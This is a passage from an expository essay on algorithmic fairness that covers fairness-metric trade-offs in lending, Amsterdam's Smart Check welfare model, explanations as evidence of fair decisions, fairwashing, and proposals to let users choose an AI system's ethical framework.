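On a graph of profit against the gap, these rules lie on a line that bends where the gap is 18 points. No rule using this model can be above the line, and any rule below it earns less than another rule with the same gap. The slope shows how much profit the bank loses for each point it takes off the gap, which is about 0.1 units until the gap reaches 18 and about 0.57 units after that. A bank that used a penalty would stop at 18 for any λ between those two values.

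The curve doesn't show that stopping at the bend is just, or who gains and loses. Below 18 points, the way to reduce the gap with the smallest loss on the other objective is to refuse strong applicants in group A by lottery. This is levelling down, because nobody in group B gets an extra loan.

A different metric would give a different curve. At the bend, the bank approves 80% of repayers in both groups, so equality of opportunity already holds. If the bank then equalises approval rates, it approves only 54% of repayers in group A, which opens a 26-point gap in equality of opportunity.

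The first row fits a pattern described in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021). When predictions are uncertain, groups with lower average outcomes often get lower true and false positive rates, even if the model ignores group membership. Here the bank refuses all the repayers in group B because it can't distinguish them well enough from the defaulters. The paper's subtitle, *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, suggests two remedies, and affirmative information can move the whole curve. If better records let the bank approve 27 of the 30 repayers in group B and 7 of the 70 defaulters, those loans would earn 13 units, so the bank would make them without any fairness constraint.

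### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make these choices for Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation burdens the applicant. According to the entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model only gave advice and employees made the final decisions.

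Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

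The journalists' technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for the original model on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
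| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

The city's measure also assumes, debatably, that wrongful flags should be counted as a share of everyone in a group. Based on the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigation. If the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The measure is fair to whole groups, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks that only people with correct applications have a claim to be left alone.

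The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. This nearly equalised the share of each group wrongly flagged, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap among flagged applicants grew substantially and that parents fared worse relative to other applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing one gap always increases another. The theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but in the lending example, adding an 18-point limit reduces the gaps in both approval rates and true positive rates.

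In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The threshold was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

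The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the journalists relied on tests that the city ran for them, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The journalists and the city agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and the responsible official stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

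Some critics had objected to the project itself, whatever metric it used. In March 2022 a council that included benefit recipients asked the city to stop, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates across nationalities could still hide unfairness to migrant women. He also asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

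## Explaining decisions so that people can check the chosen theory

A welfare applicant in Amsterdam whom Smart Check flagged might have wanted to know why the city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and why the model flagged this application. These questions need separate answers, because good reasons for the metric wouldn't show that the model had treated the applicant properly, and a list of the characteristics that raised the applicant's score wouldn't explain the city's choice of metric.

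### Explaining the choice of objective

*Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) proposes that developers use a decision tree to choose a fairness metric, then show users the path they took. Developers answer questions such as whether a policy already applies, whether the labels may be biased, and which kind of error matters more, and they write down a reason for each answer. Users then see the metric, an example of what it means, and the reasons for choosing it.

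Their example is an AI system that tests for Covid-19 within minutes but is less accurate than conventional tests. The developers want it to be fair to people above and below the age of 60. One question is whether they have true labels free of subjective human decisions. They do, because a PCR test detects the virus's genetic material with high accuracy, although it takes two or three days. They can therefore consider metrics that require true labels, such as equalised odds.

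This makes disagreements easier to locate, since someone who rejects the metric can point to the answer they disagree with. But Ruf and Detyniecki assume that researchers will eventually agree on a tree, and they didn't test whether seeing the path helps users. Whoever draws the tree also decides which options it includes. If every path ends in a standard group metric, users can't reach maximin or sufficiency and may never learn that these were options.

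A bank that chose equality of opportunity might publish a short statement: "We compare men and women. We think only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, so we aim to approve the same share of them in each group. We accept that loans to one group may default more often." The bank should also explain how a default affects the borrower, which the metric does not measure.

Most explanation software doesn't produce this kind of explanation. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, point out that explainable AI in the narrow sense covers only a model's inner workings and leaves out the moral reasons behind the system, its social setting and its results across the population. They would count information about these as explanation too.

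### Explanations as evidence of fairness

In 2016 the Los Angeles Times reported that Bank of America had refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The bank's letter cited a score from another company, SageStream, but Joseph couldn't get a satisfactory account of how SageStream had calculated it. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) uses the case to ask what kind of explanation people like Joseph should get.

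Leben's answer is that explanations are valuable to decision subjects as evidence about whether a past decision was fair. (The paper's abstract speaks of evidence that a decision was unfair and the main text of evidence that it was fair, but the same facts can serve for either.) The evidence consists of two kinds of counterfactual:

- Positive evidence is a change within the applicant's control that would have led to approval, such as paying off some debt.
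- Negative evidence is a change in something irrelevant, such as race or gender, that would not have led to approval.

Both can be stronger or weaker. If Joseph would have got the card by paying off $2,000 of debt, that is stronger evidence of fairness than if he had needed to pay off $5,000. The evidence would be weaker still if he had also needed to change careers, because that would have meant sacrificing more of his other goals.

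Leben supports the focus on control with a psychological experiment. In one of its stories, Anna, a student, can win two chocolates by solving a multiplication problem. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder problem and fails. Most people said things would have gone better if Anna had picked the other envelope, although a calculator would also have helped. This is awkward evidence for Leben's view, because Anna controlled which envelope she picked, but the result was a matter of luck, since she couldn't know what was inside.

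The argument rests on liberal egalitarianism, which Leben describes as the view that only features plausibly under people's control can justify treating them differently. On this view, a lender shouldn't use parents' education or friends' credit scores, however well they predict repayment. A utilitarian might allow both if the overall benefits were large enough. Leben sets aside utilitarianism, along with views that distribute everything by need and views that aim to repair past injustices between groups.

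Even liberal egalitarians don't apply the control test to everything. They typically hold that everyone should get emergency medical care, so a hospital should treat a severely injured drunk driver before a passenger with minor injuries. If the hospital told the driver, "We would have treated you sooner if you had been sober," it would be citing something the driver could have controlled, but the explanation would be evidence that the hospital had acted unjustly.

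Leben thinks decision subjects don't need feature attributions, because knowing that debt lowered a score doesn't tell them how much less debt would have been enough. More controversially, Leben denies that lenders owe people advice on how to succeed next time. Refusing credit can block an important opportunity, so the lender has to justify it, but after a fair refusal it owes the applicant nothing further. Applicants can't undo recent missed payments, so mentioning them isn't much use as advice, but they may still show that the refusal was fair.

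In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) defend explanations by arguing that moral duties hold between people who can share reasons with each other, an argument that doesn't depend on control. A loan officer who endorses a model's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it has none to share with the applicant, and is acting as the model's instrument. A bank would therefore have a duty to understand its decisions whichever theory of justice it followed, but the theory would still determine what counts as a good reason.

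### One refusal under four theories

Suppose Maya, a courier, applies for a loan to repair her van. The bank scores each applicant and approves those with at least 65 points.

| | Points | Maya's details | Maya's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 50 | | 50 |
| Income | 1 per 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| Debt | −1 per 1,000 | 8,000 | −8 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −6 each | 2 | −12 |
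| A parent with a degree | 8 | No | 0 |
| Total | | | 60 |

Maya is 5 points short. She would have got the loan with 5,000 less debt, 5,000 more income, one fewer missed payment or a parent with a degree. Sex earns no points, so changing it would have made no difference.

A luck egalitarian, who separates effort from circumstance, needs to know which of these changes Maya could have made. A letter that mentioned only her debt could make the refusal look fair, because it would leave out the points for a parent's degree, which count her family background against her. The missed payments are harder to judge, because if Maya missed them while she was in hospital, "one fewer missed payment" describes better luck rather than better conduct. The debt is ambiguous too, since her score would have risen by the same amount whether she or a rich aunt had paid it off. The bank's file doesn't contain these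 facts, so a full explanation would need information from Maya.

A desert theorist would require the bank to name the desert base and show that it settled the decision. Suppose the base is a record of paying debts on time. The bank should then be able to say that it would have refused Maya whatever her income and family background. It can't, because 5,000 more in income would have got her the loan even with the same record. The bank also has to explain why two missed payments make someone undeserving of a loan, since the counterfactual shows only where the bank set its threshold. If loans are limited, the bank must compare Maya's record with those of the people who got one.

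A sufficientarian wants to know whether Maya has enough, so none of the four changes matters in itself. Suppose the lender is a public agency that defines "enough" as 12,000 a year after rent and debt payments. Maya has 11,000 now and would have 13,000 with a working van. The refusal leaves her below the threshold, but it might be justified if the agency could afford only 40 loans and gave them all to other people who would otherwise have been below it. The explanation therefore has to include the threshold, Maya's position with and without the loan, and the positions of the people who got loans. If Maya would have had 15,000 either way, a strict sufficientarian would see no injustice in the refusal, even though the agency gave points for parents' education.

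To check whether the bank followed maximin, Maya, like an outside auditor, needs to know which other rules the bank could have used. Suppose the bank considered a cutoff of 60, which would have given Maya the loan. The worst-off group's average utility is 5.2 with the cutoff at 65 and 5.0 with it at 60, because the lower cutoff leads to more ruinous defaults. If the bank had no better alternative, maximin supports the rule that excluded Maya. But if the average at 60 had been 5.4, maximin would have required the lower cutoff. Maya's file, score and counterfactuals would be the same in both cases, so she couldn't tell from an explanation of her refusal alone whether the bank had followed maximin.

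The bank could publish one account of how its applicants fared and which rules it compared, and refer to it in every letter instead of repeating it each time. Maya could then see how her refusal fitted into the overall policy, although she would still have to trust the bank's figures.

### Whether to change the system or society

An explanation may also help people decide whether to complain to the institution or to demand political change. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, base a framework for this on Nancy Fraser's theory of justice. Fraser distinguishes recognition, which concerns respect for people's identities, from redistribution, which concerns material resources. Fahimi and colleagues combine this with a classification of biases by the mathematician and social scientist Paola Lopez. Someone who has received an explanation asks:

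1. Did the decision rely on an identity category, such as gender or age, or on a feature that stands in for one?
2. If so, does the system's use of it deviate from reality?
3. If it does, does the deviation result directly from a structural inequality in society?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the system has a socio-technical bias. This is an injustice of recognition, which the provider can correct and which may support a legal claim. If the system relies on an identity category but accurately reflects an unjust reality, the bias is societal. This calls for redistribution beyond the system.

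In one fictional example, a tech company's rejection letter tells an applicant that they have less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and can't program in Java. The college is a proxy for gender. The hiring system might have learned to mark down applicants from such colleges because most of the CVs in its training data came from men. Fahimi and colleagues class this as socio-technical bias. The company could add synthetic CVs to balance the data, and the applicant could use the letter to support a discrimination claim under EU law.

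In the other example, a bank refuses a loan by letter and gives three reasons: the applicant opened their oldest current account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no property loan. Past discrimination has left women with less property than men, so the last reason is linked to gender even though it looks neutral. An applicant who doesn't know about this inequality can't recognise the link from the letter. Fahimi and colleagues class the bias as societal because property does indicate financial reliability, but its ownership is unequal.

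The classification depends heavily on what counts as reality. In the hiring example, Fahimi and colleagues compare the system with the standard in anti-discrimination law, but in the credit example they compare it with existing patterns of ownership. The tech company could argue that its records accurately reflect how few women have worked in the sector, which would make its bias societal too. Fahimi and colleagues accept that the boundary isn't always clear.

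The framework may also hold the bank responsible for too little, because calling a bias societal doesn't settle what the bank owes the people it refuses. The bank can't close the gap in property ownership, but it can stop giving credit for property loans, or accept more risk when lending to people without property. Kuppler and colleagues, who would correct societal bias at the decision stage, would want the bank to consider such changes.

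### Seven claims about explanations

Many researchers expect more from explainable AI than the previous examples would support. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 papers, starting from a database search in September 2022, and identified seven typical claims. According to these claims, explanations:

1. help achieve fairness in general
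2. let people report whether a model meets a formal definition of fairness
3. let people analyse the sources of unfairness
4. let people reduce it
5. inform people's judgements about fairness
6. make people see a system as fairer
7. let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice

Deck and colleagues find that claims about explanations making AI fairer are often vague, lack a moral basis or don't match what the methods can do. Explanations of individual decisions are clearly not always needed to find unfairness, since ProPublica exposed the unequal error rates of COMPAS without them. An understandable rule can also be unjust, such as one that refuses all women.

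The sixth claim describes a doubtful goal, because people can see a system as fair for bad reasons. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable. They would prefer explanations that lead people to see a system as fair only when it is.

Claims about human oversight have a similar problem. A bank may say that its loan officers can overrule the model, but this is little protection if the explanations don't help them recognise a bad decision. Most attribution methods show which features the model used, but not how its decisions turned out across groups.

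### When other features stand in for group membership

Auditors sometimes check whether a sensitive feature, such as race, has a low attribution. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the west of a city, and a bank's model approves loans for everyone in the west and nobody in the east. Group membership has zero attribution because the model doesn't use it, yet the bank approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Many attribution methods don't account for the correlation between address and group membership, so they wouldn't show that address was a proxy for group membership.

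A high attribution doesn't prove unfairness either. Suppose a college admissions test, like the SAT in Arif Khan and colleagues' example, underestimates poorer applicants, and this lowers group B's scores by 10 points. A model that adds 10 points for group B will show a large attribution for group membership, but it estimates ability more accurately than one that uses the unadjusted scores. Removing the feature would make the attribution look better but disadvantage group B.

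The attribution test therefore presupposes a view about fairness. Deck and colleagues, drawing on Binns, note that treating any use of a sensitive feature as unfair assumes that the remaining differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. Someone who believes in formal equality of opportunity might accept that assumption. A luck egalitarian would want to know why people in group B live in the east or score lower on the test.

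Leben's negative evidence faces the same difficulty. Changing only "female" to "male" in a file won't reveal a bias that works through college or work history. Critics also object that race isn't a simple feature that can change on its own. Leben replies that the explanation should instead vary the features that most easily predict race. This is a better test, but somebody has to choose those features, and some of them may also be legitimate grounds for the decision.

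### How explanations can mislead

A company can also use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Some attribution methods test a model on altered copies of a real application. These copies can be unrealistic, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A dishonest lender could send unrealistic applications to a harmless model and real ones to a discriminatory model. The explanation would then describe the harmless model, even though the discriminatory one decides who gets a loan.

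Popoola and Sheppard (2026) generalise this trick in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They argue that any explanation method limited to a model's inputs and outputs will give the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair model. They conclude that such methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly.

Their argument works only if the unfair model behaves fairly on the cases the auditor tests and unfairly elsewhere. An auditor can avoid being misled this way by comparing real applications with the decisions people actually received. This requires the lender's records, which an individual applicant doesn't have. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that someone who sees only a single explanation from a remote provider can't detect whether the provider has falsified it. If the bank tells Maya that less debt would have been enough, she can't check this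 from the letter.

A lender can also mislead people without lying. If several models predict equally well, the lender can choose the one whose explanations look best. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that providers have an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to reveal unfairness, because these attract less negative feedback. In Maya's case, all four counterfactuals are true, and the bank could mention only her debt.

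### When explanations are themselves unfair

A model can give two people the same decision for different reasons. Suppose an applicant from group A and one from group B have the same income and debt, and both score 0.65 when the average is 0.50. In group A, income adds 0.20 and debt subtracts 0.05. In group B, income adds 0.30 and debt subtracts 0.15. The model subtracts more for the same debt in group B, which may hurt a later applicant from that group who owes more.

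Popoola and Sheppard, whose survey covers more than 300 publications, call this procedural bias. They require that explanations not depend on group once the relevant features are fixed:

P(E | X_rel = x, A) = P(E | X_rel = x, B)

E is the explanation, and X_rel is the set of relevant features, which excludes group membership and any proxy for it. Among people with the same relevant features, each possible explanation must be equally common in both groups. The pair of applicants above violates this condition.

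An uninformative explanation can easily satisfy this condition. If the bank tells everyone "our model made this decision," both groups get the same explanation, but nobody learns anything. The condition also depends on which features are relevant. If the bank counts a parent's degree as relevant, it can penalise Maya for her background and still comply.

More importantly, the condition favours some theories of justice over others. A college that adds 10 points to correct an unfair test would have to mention this to applicants from group B, so its explanations would depend on group. Roemer's method of comparing people with others from similar backgrounds would have the same result. A luck egalitarian could consider both approaches fair, so the condition fits formal equality of opportunity much better than luck egalitarianism.

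Popoola and Sheppard also propose five axioms for fair explanations:

- Similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- A person's explanation stays roughly the same if only their group changes.
- The overall distribution of explanations is about the same in each group.
- Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same on average.
- People in every group are equally able to understand an explanation, contest it and act on it.

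The third axiom can conflict with the original condition. If group B has lower incomes, an honest lender will cite low income more often in group B, even if it treats people with the same income identically. To equalise the explanations, it would have to change its lending rule or give some people inaccurate reasons. The fourth axiom is closer to the attempts to equalise the effort that refused applicants must make, and it too may require a different rule. Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing metric captures the fifth, so researchers would have to study how people use explanations.

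Explanations can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. Attribution methods often approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and the approximation may be worse for minorities, who have fewer records in the data. A bank could then make equally good decisions about minority and majority applicants but give the minority applicants less reliable reasons.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

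Experiments have mostly tested whether people notice that a model treats women or Black people worse. This is easier than working out whether the model follows maximin or sufficiency, but the results are still mixed.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to make mock parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The gap between a participant's accuracy on male and female candidates averaged 24 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the chart added. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

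However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, whatever the candidate's sex, the average gaps would be about 28, 20 and 14 points. So we would expect about the reported improvement even if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The charts also came from a random number generator rather than a real model, so the study can't show whether people would benefit from accurate information about bias.

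A larger project gives better evidence that clear explanations can reveal bias. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people about a loan model that favoured men. Each participant saw seven decisions, including those for a man and a woman who were identical in every other listed feature but got different answers. Among people who saw charts from existing explanation tools, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was fairly weak (−0.28), and the analysis suggested that it arose because people who understood the model better noticed more bias.

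Follow-up experiments changed the charts and the model separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, and redesigning the chart so that people noticed less bias raised it by 0.19. A company could therefore get part of the increase in customers' trust without making its model any fairer.

Irrelevant information can increase trust too. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black male law graduates would fail the bar exam and all other law graduates would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

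One group of participants saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's features. The added information was all accurate, but none of it showed how the model worked. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than the first group did, with average ratings of 25.3 and 16.8.

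The effect on explicit judgements of fairness was less consistent. People who saw more information rated the model as fairer on race, but their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's actual rule.

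In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of stand-in features. Their participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

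Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's biased predictions, so noticing the bias was not enough to make people correct it.

Participants recognised the university model's unfairness more often, and made more favourable predictions for women, when the researchers told them that the model gave women fewer favourable predictions and showed them which universities were linked to gender. Like the facts Maya would need to check for maximin, this information concerned the model's treatment of many people, so participants couldn't have got it from an explanation of any one application.

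## Letting a user choose the ethical framework

Some designers would let users choose a system's ethical theory themselves, rather than only explain to them which theory somebody else chose. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, argue that a machine with a single built-in theory will inevitably act against the views of people who hold another. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveys attempts to program ethical behaviour and finds no consensus on which theory suits any particular domain, so experts can't settle the choice for users.

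### Who counts as the user

Suppose the employment agency described earlier has one training place left. Lena has the worst job prospects, and Tomas has the best record of past contributions. A prioritarian rule gives the place to Lena, and a rule that rewards desert gives it to Tomas. The "user" who picks the rule could be any of these:

- The agency's managers. Their choice becomes a policy for every jobseeker, and people can read it and challenge it.
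- The caseworker at the screen. The result then depends on which caseworker happens to open the file.
- The jobseekers. Lena would presumably pick priority and Tomas desert, and the agency would still have only one place.
- The public, through a vote or an elected council. The losing side has at least had a say.

Decision subjects do have special authority over the part of the formula that represents how good or bad an outcome is for them. In the cancer-drug example, a patient who dreads the side effects more than most people do could reasonably ask for a different weight. But whether the worst-off should get priority affects everyone who needs the drug, so no single patient has the standing to decide it. Letting people set their own utilities is therefore easier to defend than letting them set the pattern of justice.

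Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, separates the question of who makes a decision from the question of who sets the values behind it. Rautenbach and Keet give an example of why the difference matters. Their software stores an "agent", the party on whose behalf the machine reasons. A smart home that detects domestic abuse might call the police if its agent is the family, but might not if its agent is the abusive husband.

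### Decision trees for organisations

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, set out their decision tree for choosing a metric in full and call it the Fairness Compass. The main questions are:

1. Does a policy require the organisation to help disadvantaged groups? If so, only metrics that compare overall decision rates remain, and the organisation chooses between equal numbers and equal proportions. If ten women and two men apply for a job, inviting two of each gives equal numbers, and inviting five women and one man gives equal proportions.
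2. Without such a policy, should the metric reflect differences in base rates? An organisation that blames these differences on past injustice or faulty data is again left with metrics that compare decision rates.
3. Are there reliable true labels? If not, metrics that need them, such as equalised odds, drop out.
4. Does a positive prediction help or harm the person? If it harms them, as in a fraud investigation, Ruf and Detyniecki generally look at how many of the people flagged were rightly flagged. If it helps them, as with a loan, they look at how many of the people who qualify get it.
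5. Does the system produce a score or a yes-or-no answer, and which errors matter most? These answers select the final metric.

*FairCompass* builds the tree into an auditing tool. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes similar controls for the people affected by decisions, who can pick metrics, join them with "and" or "or", and give each one a weight.

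The tree orders the choices, but people still need a reason for each answer. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* follows a bank that wants to improve an underprivileged group's access to credit. The bank answers "yes" to the policy question, chooses equal proportions and arrives at statistical parity. This can hurt the group, because the bank may meet the target by making loans that people can't afford. Other answers lead to equal false positive rates, which would avoid the problem. Since the bank has good intentions in both cases, it needs some way to check a metric's effects before adopting it.

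### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that lets the passenger of a self-driving car decide whom the car should protect when it can't avoid harming someone. The simple version has three settings:

- Altruist: the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people.
- Impartial: all lives count equally, and the car minimises deaths. A default rule or a random choice breaks ties.
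- Egoist: the car saves its passengers, whatever the cost to others.

Real emergencies involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues add a version that turns continuously. The passenger's life has weight x and anyone else's has weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. If x is 0.6, the calculation is:

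- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Driving on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the car would drive on, because doing so would score only 0.28. An impartial car, with x set to 0.5, would still swerve. When several people are at risk, the car also multiplies by the number of people.

### Software that stores several theories

Rautenbach and Keet's software model, Genet, has three layers:

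1. The general layer lists what any theory must specify: whose behalf the machine acts on, who counts morally, whether consequences decide what is right, and which principles apply.
2. A base theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantianism, fills in the parts that its followers share.
3. The user's own version fills in the rest, within limits. Utilitarians start with five human needs and may delete one, such as love, but can't add any. Followers of Christian divine command theory may add principles but not delete them. Kantians may not change the principles at all.

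Rautenbach and Keet give the example of Mia, an injured alcoholic who gets drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. If Mia is an egoist, her health counts against the drink. She has also set the software to give her requests no weight when she is more than 30% drunk, and she is now 85% drunk, so the robot should refuse. If Mia is a Kantian, they conclude that the robot should serve her, because refusing would treat her as a means to the robot's goal of healing her.

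Many Kantians would reject that argument and say that helping Mia drink herself ill shows little respect for her as a rational person. Genet can't settle the dispute because it stores theories and doesn't reason with them. Rautenbach and Keet worked out the arguments separately to illustrate what a machine might do. According to Nallur, a project called HERA goes further by expressing several ethical principles as logical formulae and checking which actions they permit, but a person must first specify what each action would cause.

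### A robot with user-set profiles

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, let the people a robot serves set its priorities. Each user ranks six considerations from 1 to 5. In their example, Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet. A robot is showing her the way when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to guide him to a pharmacy. Three of the rankings matter here:

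| Give precedence to | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in urgent need | 3 | 3 |

The robot then negotiates with itself:

1. It starts with Bob, who is interrupting, and considers one fact in his favour, his age. In Alice's ranking, age is worth 2, while her own child and urgency are worth 4 + 3 = 7. The robot rejects Bob's request on Alice's behalf.
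2. It switches sides and considers one fact in Alice's favour, the child. In Bob's ranking, this is worth 5, more than the 4 for his own age. The robot accepts on Bob's behalf and stays with Alice.
3. If neither side had accepted, the robot would have used a default rule, such as first come, first served. Legal rules and emergencies override the negotiation at any point.

Under these rules, the order in which the robot considers the facts can matter. If it had started with Alice's urgency, Bob's side would have compared 3 with 4 and rejected the offer. Bob had no further facts to add, so the negotiation would have ended. Under the default rule, whoever came first would then have kept the robot, which in this case was Alice.

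Reichert and colleagues ran 90 simulated negotiations among ten fictional users, and every result matched the one they had worked out by hand. The program evidently follows its rules, but no real users took part, so we don't know whether people would accept its decisions.

### When other people bear the consequences

A passenger who sets a car's ethical knob also sets the risk for pedestrians. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects that this uses other people merely as means. I may use a delivery driver to get a pizza, because the driver has agreed to the job and earns a wage from it. I can't assume the driver would also agree to be run over so that my car avoids hitting a truck.

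Contissa and colleagues reply that many legal systems excuse drivers who save their own lives at the expense of others, under the state-of-necessity defence. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance isn't in danger and may not have this defence. Giving the choice to passengers therefore puts responsibility on people whose own lives are at stake. Passengers might still have to pay compensation, and insurers could charge more for egoist settings.

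This reply doesn't apply to loan officers or caseworkers, whose own lives are never at stake in the decision. An institution could make them answerable in other ways, such as requiring written reasons and reviewing what happened to the people they turned down. It could also avoid the problem by not letting them choose the framework.

### When everyone chooses for themselves

Bracanović reports an argument by Gogoll and Müller that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing a selfish setting but everyone is worse off if all do so.

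Suppose groups A and B are the same size and share the roads. Once a year, a car from each group must either sacrifice its one passenger or kill two pedestrians from the other group. Impartial cars sacrifice the passenger, and egoist cars kill the pedestrians. The yearly deaths are:

| | B's cars impartial | B's cars egoist |
|---|---|---|
| A's cars impartial | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 0 |
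| A's cars egoist | A loses 0, B loses 3 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

A loses one fewer person by choosing egoist cars, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both choose egoist cars, each loses two people instead of one. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm.

The best reply is that a compulsory setting might keep people from buying self-driving cars, since surveys suggest that many people would rather ride in one that protects them. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, impartial self-driving cars would cause 20, and egoist ones 25. If everyone would buy an egoist car but only half would buy an impartial one, there would be about 60 deaths a year under a compulsory impartial setting and 25 under free choice. The case for compulsion therefore depends on how many people it would stop from buying the cars.

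The service robot has a similar weakness. Bob could rank elderly people at 5 and everyone else at 1. Alice's child and urgency would then be worth only 2 to his side, so it would never accept her request, and the worst he could expect is the default rule. If everyone did this, the robot would usually serve whoever came first, and the profiles would be pointless. Reichert and colleagues apply each user's ranking to everybody and suggest checking some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass. But a robot can't check a ranking, because it is an opinion, and they leave fully strategic behaviour to future work.

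### Identical applicants and different officials

Suppose two jobseekers have identical files, with poor prospects and few past contributions. One gets a training place because their caseworker has chosen priority, and the other doesn't because their caseworker has chosen desert. The agency can't point to any difference between the jobseekers that justifies the result, so it has violated the principle of treating like cases alike.

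If the agency assigns caseworkers at random, group metrics might not show it, just as they wouldn't show that a bank decides loans by tossing a coin.

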